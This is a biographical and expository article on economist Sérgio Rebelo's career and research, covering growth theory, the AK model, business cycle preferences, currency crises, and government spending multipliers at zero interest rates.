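# Sergio Rebelo: his career and his work in macroeconomics, from growth theory to automation and AI

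## From Lisbon to Rochester and Kellogg: education, posts and honors, 1976–2026

Sérgio Rebelo, born in Portugal in 1959, is a macroeconomist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management in Evanston, Illinois. Most of his research is on economic growth, business cycles, exchange rates, and the effects of taxes and government spending. Since 2017 he has also written with João Guerreiro and Pedro Teles on whether governments should tax robots and how they should regulate artificial intelligence.

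That later work is why his name comes up in debates about automation. Kellogg Insight, the school's research magazine, has presented it to general readers. The articles collected in its *Sergio Rebelo* include one on a "robot tax" from December 2017 and one on regulating AI from February 2024. This work is fairly close to traditional macroeconomics. A robot is capital, like a lathe or a truck, so a robot tax is a tax on one kind of capital. Economists studied how taxes on capital affect wages, investment and growth long before robot taxes became a political topic, and Rebelo did a good deal of that work himself.

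### What macroeconomists model

Macroeconomists study whole economies, including their total output, employment, prices, investment and trade. Their models are sets of equations that describe how households, firms and governments make decisions and how those decisions combine.

Growth is the rise of output over decades. Americans in 2007, for example, produced several times as much per person as Americans did in 1907. Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in income, since income per person doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent a year and in about 35 years at 2 percent. The business cycle is the rise and fall of output and employment around their long-run trend. In the recession of 2007–09, US output fell by about 4 percent and unemployment climbed to 10 percent, and both later recovered.

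Governments have tried to smooth the business cycle for most of the past century. The short history in Clark Center Forum's *Keeping Things Steady* (2026) begins with John Maynard Keynes, who argued that policymakers could use public budgets and monetary policy to counter recessions and unsustainable booms. The Keynesian model lost much of its authority in the 1970s, when the relationship it implied between inflation and unemployment broke down. Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago gave a reason in 1976: people change their behavior when policy changes, so past statistical patterns are a poor guide to what a new policy will do. Many younger economists responded by building models that start with what households and firms want and can afford. Rebelo was a student in those years, and nearly all his models are of this type.

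Such a model needs numbers before it can produce any. Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces selected facts about a real economy. Take the common assumption that output *Y* depends on capital *K*, hours worked *N* and a level of productivity *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *N*^(1−α)

If markets are competitive, the exponent α equals capital owners' share of national income. That share is roughly a third in national accounts, so the modeler sets α to one third.

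Calculating δ, the rate at which capital wears out, requires one more step. On a balanced growth path, output, consumption and capital grow at constant rates while hours worked stay steady. Each year's investment must replace worn-out capital and increase the stock at the rate *g*, so investment divided by capital equals δ + *g*. If capital is worth two and a half years of output and investment is 20 percent of output, that ratio is 0.20 / 2.5, or 8 percent. With growth of 3 percent, δ must be 5 percent.

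After setting the parameters this way, the modeler simulates the economy and compares the results with facts not used in the calibration, such as how much more investment swings than consumption. The method is transparent and lets economists experiment with policies that no government has tried. Since the 1980s, econometricians have objected that simple calibration gives no margin of error. A model may also match a few facts for the wrong reasons.

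The other recurring idea in Rebelo's work is the distorting tax, which changes what people or firms choose to do and so causes a loss beyond the money collected. For example, an employer might be willing to pay $20 for an hour's work that a worker would do for anything above $17. Without a tax, they make a deal and share a gain of $3. A 20 percent tax on wages would leave the worker with at most $16, so the worker turns down the job, the government collects nothing, and the $3 gain is lost.

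Across a whole market, the loss is approximately half the tax per hour times the number of hours lost. The hours lost also rise with the tax, so doubling the tax roughly quadruples the loss. A fixed charge of, say, $1,000 on every adult would avoid this loss because nobody could lower the bill by working less, but it would take the same sum from a cleaner as from a surgeon. Governments that care about inequality therefore accept some distortion, and much of the theory of taxation is about how much to accept and where to put it.

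### Education in Lisbon and Rochester

Rebelo studied economics at the Portuguese Catholic University in Lisbon from 1976 and received his *licenciatura*, the Portuguese first degree, in July 1981. He stayed on as an instructor until 1984 while working toward a master's degree at the Technical University of Lisbon, which he received in April 1985. The degree was in operations research, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources. Macroeconomists borrow heavily from that field. For example, a household deciding how much to save each year faces the same sort of problem as a warehouse manager deciding how much stock to hold each month.

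By the time he received his Lisbon degree, he was already in the United States. He entered the doctoral program at the University of Rochester in the fall of 1984, according to Duarte (1998) in *Sérgio T. Rebelo '89*, a profile for the university's economics department. Portugal's National Institute for Scientific Research and the University of Rochester gave him fellowships, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for a year of dissertation work in 1987–88. He received his MA in May 1987 and his PhD in February 1989.

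Robert King and Paul Romer supervised the dissertation. King, who later moved to the University of Virginia and then to Boston University, was one of the main developers of real business cycle theory, which attributes recessions and booms largely to changes in productivity and to how households and firms respond to them. Romer was at the start of his career and would later share the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics. In a 1986 paper that grew out of his own doctoral thesis, he had built a model in which investment in knowledge inside the economy sustains growth, whereas older theories had relied on technical progress from outside. Duarte recounts that Rebelo's dissertation research led to two well-known papers, one on business cycles, written with King and their Rochester colleague Charles Plosser, and one on growth.

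When his first university gave him its career award in 2007, Rebelo thanked it by video link and called his education there decisive for his work as an economist, researcher and teacher, according to Católica-Lisbon's *Sérgio Rebelo distinguished with the Career Award 2007*.

### Appointments

Rebelo joined Kellogg in 1988, several months before Rochester awarded his doctorate. His academic posts since then, and the Bank of Portugal position he held alongside them, are listed below.

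| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–91 | Kellogg, Northwestern University | Assistant professor of finance |
| 1990–92 | Portuguese Catholic University | Assistant professor |
| 1990–92 | Bank of Portugal | Research coordinator |
| 1991–92 | Kellogg, Northwestern University | Associate professor of finance |
| 1992–97 | University of Rochester | Associate professor of economics |
| 1997–present | Kellogg, Northwestern University | Distinguished professor of international finance |

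Kellogg School of Management's *Sergio Rebelo* lists him for 1991–92 as an associate professor in Evanston, an assistant professor in Lisbon and a research coordinator at Portugal's central bank, without indicating how he divided his time. The page also lists "Director, Portuguese Catholic University" twice. The repetition is probably correct, since his curriculum vitae gives two directorships for that year, one of an MBA program in finance and one of an executive program in banking.

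From 1990 to 1992, Rebelo also coordinated a World Bank research project with King, William Easterly and Ross Levine on whether national policies affect long-run growth. He had addressed that question theoretically in his dissertation, and the project let him study it across countries.

Rochester rehired him in 1992, but he spent the first academic year as an Olin Fellow at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to his NBER profile, he has "very fond memories" of it.

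Rebelo returned to Kellogg in July 1997 as the Tokai Bank Distinguished Professor, a chair named for a commercial bank based in Nagoya, Japan. Tokai merged with Sanwa Bank in 2002 to form UFJ Bank, which merged with the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi in 2006. The combined bank took the name MUFG Bank in 2018, and the chair was renamed for it in September 2019, according to Rebelo. He also chaired Kellogg's finance department from 2000 to 2002.

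### Editorial and advisory work

Rebelo was an associate editor of five journals, helping their editors decide which papers to publish. These included the *American Economic Review* (1995–2001) and the *Journal of Economic Growth* (1997–2004). He served longest at the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, starting in 1995. The Kellogg School of Management lists that post as current, but Rebelo himself gives an end date of 2023, which is more specific and therefore more reliable.

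He is a research associate of the NBER and a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based network of economists. Some profiles, including the St. Louis Fed's *Rebelo, Sergio*, mistakenly link him to the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a separate institute in Washington with the same initials. RePEc's *Sergio Rebelo*, an entry in an online index of economic research, lists the London organization.

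His advisory work has been mostly for central banks and international institutions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Sergio T. Rebelo* lists work for the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Federal Reserve Board, the European Central Bank and the European Commission, as well as two private research groups, the McKinsey Global Institute and the Global Markets Institute at Goldman Sachs. He sat on the academic advisory council of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago from 2015 to 2017, and in 2015 he advised the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's conduct. His background paper with Martin Eichenbaum and Carlos Resende on the IMF and the Portuguese crisis appeared in an IMF volume in 2017.

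Eichenbaum, a Northwestern economist, is his most frequent co-author, and the two have run the university's Center for International Macroeconomics together. Since 2004 the center has organized a yearly workshop that introduces central bank economists to new monetary models and techniques. According to Northwestern University's *Sergio Rebelo Named Walder Award Winner*, about 350 people had attended by early 2013, from institutions including the IMF, the European Central Bank and several regional Federal Reserve banks.

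### Honors, teaching and present role

In 2006 the fellows of the Econometric Society, an international association of economists who work with mathematics and statistics, elected Rebelo a fellow. The same year, the President of Portugal made him a Grand Officer of the Order of Santiago da Espada, a state honor for achievement in science, literature and the arts. The Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon gave him its science prize in 2008.

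Rebelo won Northwestern's Walder Award for Research Excellence, a $15,000 prize that goes to one researcher a year from any of the university's schools. His Kellogg page lists the award under 2012 and his curriculum vitae lists it under 2013. The university announced it in March 2013, but it was the award for 2012, because the prize was first given in 2002 and he was the eleventh recipient.

In April 2025 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society founded in 1780, elected Rebelo a member. He was one of nine Northwestern faculty among nearly 250 new members nationwide (*Nine Northwestern faculty elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences*, 2025). The Academy's description of his contributions covers growth theory, structural change, taxation, government spending when interest rates are near zero, currency devaluations, financial speculation, and the utility functions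 that economists use in business cycle models, but does not mention robots or AI. His standing among economists rests on the older work, which his papers on automation draw on.

Students in Kellogg's Executive MBA, a degree for managers who keep their jobs while they study, have named Rebelo outstanding professor 35 times, up from 22 as of early 2013. He has also won the school's Sidney J. Levy Teaching Award five times, most recently for 2024–25, and its professor of the year award in 2007. One of his courses, on international finance, covers how to value foreign businesses, compare borrowing in different currencies and manage exchange-rate risk. Another surveys the economies of the main business regions, from the United States and China to Latin America and Africa.

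By the spring of 2025 he was both teaching in the Executive MBA program and running it as faculty director, the title given in the election announcement from the Kellogg School of Management (2025). In August 2026 the school still listed him in that role and as MUFG Bank Distinguished Professor.

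## Growth and business cycles: the work that made his name, 1988–2009

Rebelo was still a doctoral student when he published a two-part article with Robert King and Charles Plosser in 1988. They started from the neoclassical growth model, which Robert Solow had developed in 1956 to explain growth over decades. In that model, households save part of their income and turn it into capital. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so growth can continue forever only if technology keeps improving for reasons outside the model.

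In *Production, Growth and Business Cycles I* (1988), King, Plosser and Rebelo let households choose how many hours to work and studied what happens when productivity moves around its trend. They presented the growth model as the basic framework for this line of research, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had opened in 1982.

### One model for growth and fluctuations

Output in these models takes the form

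*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *XN*)

where *K* is capital and *N* is hours worked. Groth (2016), in *Lecture notes in macroeconomics*, describes the two technology terms. *X* rises along a predictable path and makes each hour of work more productive, while *A* is a random factor that raises or lowers productivity. Long-run growth comes from *X* and business cycles come from *A*.

Equations like these rarely have an exact solution, so King, Plosser and Rebelo used an approximation. They divided output, consumption and capital by *X*, which removes the growth and leaves a steady state, a resting point where nothing changes. Near that point, each equation is almost a straight line in percentage deviations. If capital's share of income is one third, for example, the production function becomes

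output deviation = productivity deviation + ⅓ × capital deviation + ⅔ × hours deviation

If productivity is 1 percent above trend, hours are 0.6 percent above trend and capital is on trend, output is 1.4 percent above trend. A computer can solve a set of such linear equations quickly. The approximation works well for ordinary recessions but less well for a depression, when the economy is far from its steady state.

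King and colleagues thought the approach promising but reported a serious shortcoming. Output stays away from its trend for long only if the productivity changes are themselves long-lasting, because capital responds slowly. If yearly investment is normally 8 percent of the capital stock, a year of investment 10 percent above normal adds only 0.8 percent to the stock, which raises the next year's output by less than 0.3 percent.

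### Why hours stay steady as wages rise

Balanced growth puts a restriction on what households want. Wages rise without limit along such a path, yet hours must stay the same. King, Plosser and Rebelo derived the utility functions that make this possible. With *C* for consumption and *L* for leisure, they are

*u*(*C*, *L*) = log *C* + *v*₁(*L*), if σ = 1

*u*(*C*, *L*) = [*C*^(1−σ) / (1−σ)] × *v*₂(*L*), if σ is any other positive number

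The parameter σ measures how much households dislike uneven consumption over time. The functions *v*₁ and *v*₂ describe the value of leisure and can take many shapes.

The logarithmic case shows why this works. A household adds hours until the goods that one more hour buys are worth exactly as much to it as the leisure it gives up. An hour buys *W* goods, where *W* is the real wage, and each extra good is worth 1/*C*, so

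*W* / *C* = *v*₁′(*L*)

where *v*₁′(*L*) is the value of a little more leisure. On a balanced growth path wages and consumption grow at the same rate. The left side is therefore constant, and so is leisure. Suppose both wages and consumption double. An hour of work then buys twice as many goods, but each is worth half as much to a household that already has twice as many. When σ is not 1, the right side becomes *v*₂′(*L*) / [(1−σ)*v*₂(*L*)], which again depends on leisure alone.

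Economists now call these KPR preferences, after King, Plosser and Rebelo. The assumption of steady hours fits the United States after World War II fairly well. But over more than a century, hours per worker have fallen in most rich countries, so the assumption suits business cycle research better than studies of very long-run history.

### The AK model

*Production, Growth and Business Cycles II* (King, Plosser and Rebelo, 1988), the second part of the article, proposed extensions that included distorting taxes and growth generated inside the model. Rebelo combined the two in his best-known solo paper, *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1991. By July 2025, the EconPapers index listed 1,733 citations to it.

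The paper was about why some countries grow so much faster than others. In the neoclassical model, taxes can change a country's level of income but cannot change its long-run growth rate, which equals the pace of outside technical progress. Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, the working-paper version, presented models in which a tax can slow growth permanently. The simplest is the AK model:

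*Y* = *AK*

Here *A* is a constant and *K* is capital, broadly defined to include skills as well as machines and buildings. Doubling capital always doubles output. Rebelo knew that economists usually dismissed this equation because labor and land seem to have no place in it, and he spends much of the paper showing that richer models behave similarly.

Finding the growth rate takes three steps. One more unit of capital produces *A* units of output a year. If the government takes a share τ of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the owner's return is

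*r* = (1−τ)*A* − δ

Households then decide how much to consume now and how much later. They are impatient and discount the future at a rate ρ, while σ measures how strongly they prefer even consumption over time. Their best plan is for consumption to grow at the rate (*r* − ρ)/σ. They postpone more consumption when the return *r* is high, and less when they are more impatient or have a stronger preference for even consumption.

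Finally, *A* does not fall as capital accumulates, so the return never falls either. Consumption, capital and output all grow at the same rate *g* from the start:

*g* = [(1−τ)*A* − δ − ρ] / σ

If *A* = 0.12, δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.03 and σ = 2, growth without a tax is (0.12 − 0.05 − 0.03)/2, or 2 percent a year. A 25 percent tax on output reduces (1−τ)*A* to 0.09 and growth to 0.5 percent. After 50 years, income is about 2.7 times its starting level in the untaxed economy and 1.3 times in the taxed one. A tax of one third reduces growth to zero.

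The same 25 percent tax reduces output far less in the neoclassical model. If capital's share of income is one third, output eventually settles about 13 percent below the path it would have followed, and then grows as fast as before. In the AK example, the loss exceeds 50 percent after half a century and keeps growing.

Rebelo's comparison assumes that the government spends the revenue on things that neither raise private productivity nor change how much people value additional consumption. A tax that pays for useful roads or courts could do less damage, or even help. The comparison also depends on a broad definition of capital. Households in the untaxed example invest 58 percent of output, which is implausibly high for machines and buildings alone, but less so if the figure includes the time and money people put into education.

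### Land, skills and the choice of tax

Rebelo gave land a role by dividing the economy into two sectors. One uses a fraction of the capital stock to make new capital, and its output is proportional to the capital it uses. The other combines the remaining capital with land to make consumption goods. With φ for the fraction of capital *K* in the consumption sector and *T* for land, the two production functions are

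investment = *A*(1−φ)*K*

*C* = *B*(φ*K*)^α × *T*^(1−α)

Consumption grows more slowly than capital because land is fixed. Its growth rate without taxes is

α(*A* − δ − ρ) / [1 − α(1−σ)]

If α is 0.8 and the other numbers are as before, capital grows by 2.2 percent a year and consumption by 1.8 percent. Neither *B* nor *T* appears in the formula, so a country with more land is richer but does not grow faster.

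A tax on investment works like a fall in *A*. Investors get less new capital for what they spend, so growth slows. A permanent consumption tax works like a fall in *B*, which makes people poorer without changing their incentive to save. If the tax takes a fifth of consumption spending, a household loses a fifth to the tax whether it consumes today or saves and consumes in ten years. A proportional income tax amounts to taxing consumption and investment at the same rate, and the investment part slows growth.

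Other versions of the model separated skills from physical capital. In these versions, an income tax still lowers growth, but by less, because people move resources from physical capital into producing skills, which is not taxed. In the extreme case, which Robert Lucas had studied in 1988, people use only their time to acquire skills. An income tax then reduces the wages they give up while learning and the higher wages they earn later by the same proportion, so long-run growth does not change.

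Because these results varied, the size of the effect had to be estimated from data. Rebelo pointed to studies that linked faster growth with secure property rights and with low government consumption, but called for much more evidence. In *Public Policy and Economic Growth*, King and Rebelo (1990) calculated that taxes could determine whether an economy stagnated or grew rapidly, especially if it was small and open to foreign capital. In basic models of this kind, a 10 percent rise in the income tax rate could reduce household welfare by 40 times as much as in the neoclassical model.

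### What the evidence did to the result

In 1993 Rebelo and William Easterly, then at the World Bank, published a test of this prediction and found only weak support for it. Their study of fiscal policy and growth covered about 100 countries from 1970 to 1988, though *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2012) later put the number at 125. Easterly and Rebelo tried several measures of tax rates. Higher taxes went with slower growth in some regressions, but the relationship often disappeared when they controlled for other factors or changed the set of countries. Public investment in transport and communication was more consistently linked with growth.

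One possible defense of the theory is that many studies use tax revenue as a share of GDP instead of the marginal tax rate. The marginal rate is the rate on the next dollar earned, and it affects the decision to invest. According to *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, revenue as a share of GDP depends on growth and can even rise with it, so a regression could miss harm that taxes do to growth. The study nevertheless concluded that past US tax reforms had added only a little to growth.

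In *Growth Effects of Flat-Rate Taxes* (1995), Stokey and Rebelo used one general model to find out why economists disagreed about how much tax reform could change growth in the United States. The estimates the paper cites range from zero (Lucas, 1990) to eight percentage points (Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Peter Rossi, 1993). The assumptions that caused the disagreement included the shares of physical capital and skills in production, how fast both wear out, and how readily households postpone consumption. How easily firms can substitute one input for another mattered little.

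The AK model shows why such assumptions matter. In it, a tax τ reduces growth by τ*A*/σ, so doubling σ halves the reduction. After comparing the estimates with US experience, Stokey and Rebelo agreed with Lucas that tax reform would have little or no effect on US growth.

The rise in US income taxes was close to a natural experiment. Federal income taxes brought in less than 2 percent of GDP between 1913 and 1940 and about 15 percent by the early 1940s. In the worked example above, raising the tax rate by 13 percentage points would cut annual growth by about 0.8 percentage points. But Stokey and Rebelo found no statistically significant difference between average growth before and after World War II.

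Charles Jones made a broader objection the same year in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995). He fitted a straight trend to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 percent too high. Average growth was 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterward. He argued that if lasting policy changes cause lasting changes in growth, either no such policy changed much in a century or the changes happened to cancel out.

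The US figures alone are weaker evidence than they look, because growth varies so much from year to year. Jones's 95 percent confidence interval for the change in growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, a range that easily includes a fall of 0.8 points.

His evidence on investment is harder to answer. In the AK model, a permanent rise in the investment rate permanently raises growth. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from just over 4 percent of GDP to more than 7 percent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and from about 3.5 percent to more than 9 percent in Japan. Yet growth showed no lasting increase, and it slowed in France, Germany and Japan.

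In France, total investment rose from 18.4 percent of GDP in 1950–54 to 23.7 percent in 1985–88. With physical capital worth two and a half years of output, each additional point of investment should add 0.4 points to growth in an AK model, so French growth should have risen by roughly 2 points. Instead, it fell by an average of almost 0.09 points a year between 1950 and 1988.

Jones also estimated how long a rise in investment lifts growth, using data for 15 rich countries. In his basic estimates, most of the effect came in the first year, and it was negligible after about six. When he corrected for the possibility that growth drives investment, the effect still lasted less than eight years. A one-point rise in total investment eventually left output about 1.1 percent higher, roughly what the neoclassical model implies.

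Later work has given the AK model some support. Higher investment and faster growth go together in data going back to the nineteenth century and in postwar comparisons across many countries. Policies can also change how much people work or how much capital they use per unit of output, which might hide the link for a few decades. Investment may therefore have some lasting effect on growth, but this evidence does not support the large tax effects found in the early calculations.

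By 2012 Rebelo had changed the theory. He and Nir Jaimovich, then at Duke University, concluded that countries' tax rates are not strongly associated with their growth, and that many models, including Rebelo's own from 1991, were inconsistent with this. They ran new regressions for rich countries in 1965–2010, which again showed no reliable relationship. Yet they also thought that very bad incentives plainly hurt growth, citing China before the reforms of 1979 and India under its system of business permits.

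Jaimovich and Rebelo explained both observations with a model in which growth comes from innovation and people differ greatly in their talent for it. A moderate tax on profits leads the least talented innovators to take ordinary jobs. Growth hardly changes, because a few exceptional people produce most of the innovations and still earn far more than they could as employees. Once taxes are high enough to drive those people out, growth collapses. Voters who understand this choose moderate rates, so the data contain few examples of such a collapse. Jaimovich and Rebelo kept the 1991 idea that incentives affect long-run growth but dropped the prediction that every increase in the tax rate does about the same harm.

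### Do recessions require technology to get worse?

Business cycle theory also had problems in the 1990s. Economists usually measured changes in technology with the Solow residual, the part of output growth that growth in capital and hours cannot explain. Suppose output falls by 3 percent, hours fall by 2 percent and the capital stock does not change. If hours have a weight of two thirds, their decline explains about 1.3 percentage points of the fall in output. The remaining 1.7 points count as a decline in technology.

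Critics found such declines hard to believe because firms rarely lose technical knowledge. King and Rebelo (1999), in *Resuscitating real business cycles*, accepted much of this criticism. The basic model needs large technology shocks to produce realistic cycles. The Solow residual provides shocks that large, but it implies that technology often gets worse. Studies that allowed for unobserved changes in how intensively firms use their inputs found much smaller shocks.

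King and Rebelo responded by putting those hidden changes into the model. Firms own a fixed number of machines in the short run, but can run them for more or fewer hours. In the example above, if firms also ran their machines 5 percent less, this would explain the whole 1.7 percent, and technology need not have declined.

Small shocks also have larger effects when firms can vary how hard they run their machines. When technology improves, firms run their machines harder. Each hour of work then produces more, wages rise, people work more, and output grows by more than the improvement alone would cause. By adding this feature to their model, King and Rebelo obtained realistic business cycles from small changes in technology that were never negative, so a recession could begin when technology merely stopped improving.

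This was a good reply to the complaint that the shocks were implausibly large, but a weaker one to economists who doubted that technology causes most recessions, because similar models with other disturbances, such as changes in monetary policy, can match the same data about equally well.

### Structural change and news about the future

In every country that has become rich, workers have moved out of farming and into services. Balanced growth can't explain this shift either, because if every part of the economy grew at the same rate, farming would keep its share of output forever. Piyabha Kongsamut, Rebelo and Danyang Xie addressed this problem in a 2001 article, *Beyond Balanced Growth*. In their model, people need a minimum amount of food before they value anything else, and they provide some services for themselves at home.

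To illustrate the effect, suppose that all prices equal 1, people need at least 10 units of food, and they provide themselves with services worth 10 at home. They spend 10 percent of their income on food beyond the minimum and 20 percent on manufactures. They want services worth 70 percent of their income, including the 10 they provide at home.

| Income | Food | Manufactures | Purchased services |
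|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |

Farming shrinks and services expand, while the economy can still have a constant interest rate and steady growth in the long run. The weakness is that the minimum of food and the home services must have exactly the same value, as they do here, and nothing in an actual economy guarantees that.

Rebelo's work with Jaimovich addressed a different puzzle, about how the economy responds to news of future productivity. Investors often seem to invest more when they expect new technology and cut back when they are disappointed. In the standard business cycle model, however, good news lowers output before the technology arrives, because people feel richer and so consume more and work less.

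In a 2009 article in the *American Economic Review*, Jaimovich and Rebelo made three changes. They let firms vary how hard they run their machines, as in the 1999 model, and made it costly to change investment abruptly, so that firms expecting to need more capital start early. They also replaced the 1988 preferences with

*u* = (*C* − ψ*N*^θ*H*)^(1−σ) / (1−σ)

The parameters ψ and θ govern how unpleasant work is. *H* depends on current and past consumption through a parameter γ between 0 and 1:

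*H* today = (*C* today)^γ × (*H* yesterday)^(1−γ)

When γ is 1, *H* equals consumption and the function belongs to the KPR class. When γ is close to 0, *H* barely moves in the short run, so people who feel richer reduce their work only gradually, and hours still stay steady over the long run. Good news about future technology then raises consumption, investment, hours and output together, and disappointing news can start a recession even if current technology has not declined.

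## Currency crises, government spending and epidemics, 2001–2021

Money plays almost no part in the models that made Rebelo's name. In the late 1990s, usually working with Martin Eichenbaum, he turned to problems in which printing money, fixing exchange rates and setting interest rates matter. They began with the Asian crisis of 1997, when Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea let their currencies fall within about six months of one another.

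### How bank rescues can break a fixed exchange rate

A government that fixes its exchange rate promises to swap its currency for, say, dollars at a set price. In older theories of currency crises, the government runs deficits and loses its dollar reserves until it has to break the promise. The Asian countries did not fit these theories. In an early draft of their paper on the crisis, Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (1998) pointed out that the governments had surpluses or small deficits, and that each held more than enough foreign reserves to buy back its entire monetary base (cash plus banks' deposits at the central bank). Craig Burnside was then at the World Bank and later moved to Duke University.

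According to Burnside, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2001), in *Prospective Deficits and the Asian Currency Crisis*, the published version, the deficits that mattered were still in the future. Banks were failing, and people expected governments to rescue them and to pay part of the bill by printing money. The argument starts from the government's long-run budget:

net debt today = present value of future surpluses + present value of revenue from printing money

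The surpluses leave out interest payments. In the model, a government with a permanently fixed exchange rate earns nothing from the last term, because prices at home follow prices abroad, so people want only a certain amount of local money and swap any extra for foreign assets. If people learn that bank rescues will reduce future surpluses, and the government will not raise taxes or cut other spending, it must eventually print money and give up the fixed rate.

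Suppose the rescues have a present value of 20 percent of GDP and the real interest rate is 4 percent. The government then needs to raise 0.8 percent of GDP a year by printing money. If people hold money worth 10 percent of GDP, this requires inflation of 8 percent a year. Borrowing to defend the exchange rate for five more years raises the bill to 24 percent of GDP and the required inflation rate to almost 10 percent.

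The fixed exchange rate collapses before the government starts printing money. People who foresee inflation want to hold less local money, so they rush to exchange it while they can still get the old rate. In one version of the model, the government abandons the fixed rate when its net debt reaches a limit, and the rush pushes the debt to that limit. Burnside and colleagues calibrated the model to Korea and Thailand and found that the collapse came after the bad news about banks but before any change in monetary policy. The data up to the collapse would show no large deficit, rapid money growth or high inflation, so an economist might well conclude that speculators had attacked a healthy economy.

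Many Asian policymakers believed the crisis was self-fulfilling. In their view, speculators sold the currencies only because they expected them to fall, and the IMF should have lent enough to fend off the speculators. Both theories are consistent with statistics that showed no sign of trouble before the crisis, so Burnside and colleagues also looked at share prices. The market value of the financial sector had been falling well before the crisis in Korea and Thailand and, to a lesser extent, in Malaysia and the Philippines.

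Investors evidently knew that the banks were in trouble. It is harder to show that they expected governments to print money. The draft relied mainly on the argument that no government would raise taxes during a banking collapse. Weak banks could also have made a panic more likely, so the two theories partly overlap. The draft said that prospective deficits had caused the crisis, while the published abstract calls them "a principal cause."

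### Why prices lag behind a falling currency

Argentina kept its peso equal to one US dollar for more than ten years and abandoned the link in January 2002. By the end of that year a dollar cost about 3.4 pesos, but consumer prices had risen by only about 41 percent. A basket of goods that used to cost 100 pesos, or $100, now cost 141 pesos, or about $41. Argentina's real exchange rate, the price of its goods relative to foreign goods measured in the same currency, had fallen by almost 60 percent.

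If every product had a single world price in dollars, Argentine prices would have more than tripled. Burstein, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2005), in *Large Devaluations and the Real Exchange Rate*, attributed most of the gap between that and the smaller actual rise to goods and services that do not cross borders, such as haircuts, rents and bus rides, because their prices adjust slowly. Ariel Burstein is an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The three studied Argentina in detail, using consumer price data, supermarket scanner records and their own survey of prices in Buenos Aires. They also examined Brazil, Korea, Mexico and Thailand.

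The shop price of even an imported good includes local transport, wages and rent. If these local costs make up half the shop price, and the price of a dollar doubles while local costs rise by 10 percent, the shop price rises by 55 percent. If households spend half their money on such goods and half on purely local services, consumer prices rise by about 33 percent, a third of the rise in the dollar.

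The 2005 paper did not settle why local prices move so slowly. In a 2007 follow-up, *Modeling Exchange Rate Pass Through After Large Devaluations*, Burstein and colleagues worked out when sellers choose to keep these prices unchanged. They also added a second cause, the other economic shocks that often accompany a large devaluation. A country made poorer by these shocks spends less on local services, which holds their prices down.

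Rebelo and Eichenbaum also studied the carry trade, in which an investor borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. Borrowing yen at 1 percent and lending Australian dollars at 5 percent earns 4 percent if the exchange rate does not move. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Do peso problems explain the returns to the carry trade?*, found that the average profits were large and unrelated to the usual measures of risk. They attributed the profits to a "peso problem," a rare bad event that investors fear but that may not appear in the data. In their account, the losses need not be enormous to explain the profits, because they come when investors value each dollar unusually highly.

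### Government spending when interest rates are zero

In December 2008 the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero, and two months later Congress passed a large stimulus program. Economists disagreed about the size of the government spending multiplier, which is the rise in output for each extra dollar of government purchases. A multiplier above one means private spending rises too. Existing estimates ran from about 0.8 to 1.2. In real business cycle models the multiplier is usually below one, because households expect to pay for the purchases through taxes and so consume less.

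Christiano, Eichenbaum and Rebelo (2011), in *When Is the Government Spending Multiplier Large?*, argued that the answer depends on what the central bank does. Lawrence Christiano is another Northwestern macroeconomist. The key quantity is the real interest rate:

real interest rate = nominal interest rate − expected inflation

In normal times, government purchases raise output, firms' costs and inflation. The central bank then raises its interest rate by more than inflation has risen, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and private demand weakens. The multiplier in the simplest version of the model is 1.05.

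Suppose households suddenly want to save much more, and the central bank cuts its rate to zero and can go no further. Output falls, which lowers firms' costs, and people begin to expect lower prices. If they expect prices to fall by 2 percent, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of 2 percent, which encourages even more saving and deepens the recession. Government purchases counter this by raising output and expected inflation. If they reduce expected deflation to 1 percent, the real rate drops to 1 percent and households spend more, which raises output and expected inflation again. In the same simple model, the multiplier is now 3.7.

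That number is fragile. With the paper's other baseline values filled in, including an 80 percent chance each quarter that the rate stays at zero for another quarter, the multiplier is approximately

(0.0537 − 0.8κ) / (0.0416 − 1.12κ)

where κ measures how strongly inflation responds to firms' costs. The baseline κ of 0.03 gives 3.7, but 0.02 gives about 2 and 0.035 almost 11, because the denominator is close to zero. The same denominator appears in the formula for the fall in output. Spending is therefore most powerful in economies where the recession at zero rates would be worst.

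Christiano and colleagues also used a larger model with capital and slow-moving wages and prices. Christiano and Eichenbaum had estimated its parameters from US data with David Altig and Jesper Lindé. This model's multipliers are smaller and probably more accurate.

| Model | Central bank adjusts its rate | Rate stays constant, as at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, without capital | 1.05 | 3.7 |
| Simple, with capital | 0.9 | about 4 |
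| Larger, spending lasts 8 quarters | about 1, falling to 0.7 | about 1.2 |
| Larger, spending lasts 12 quarters | below 1 | 1.6, rising to 2.3 |

A serious objection is that governments are slow. By the time they have planned a bridge and hired the builders, the recession may be over and interest rates back above zero. John Cogan, John Taylor and two co-authors had found only modest multipliers in 2010 using a similar model.

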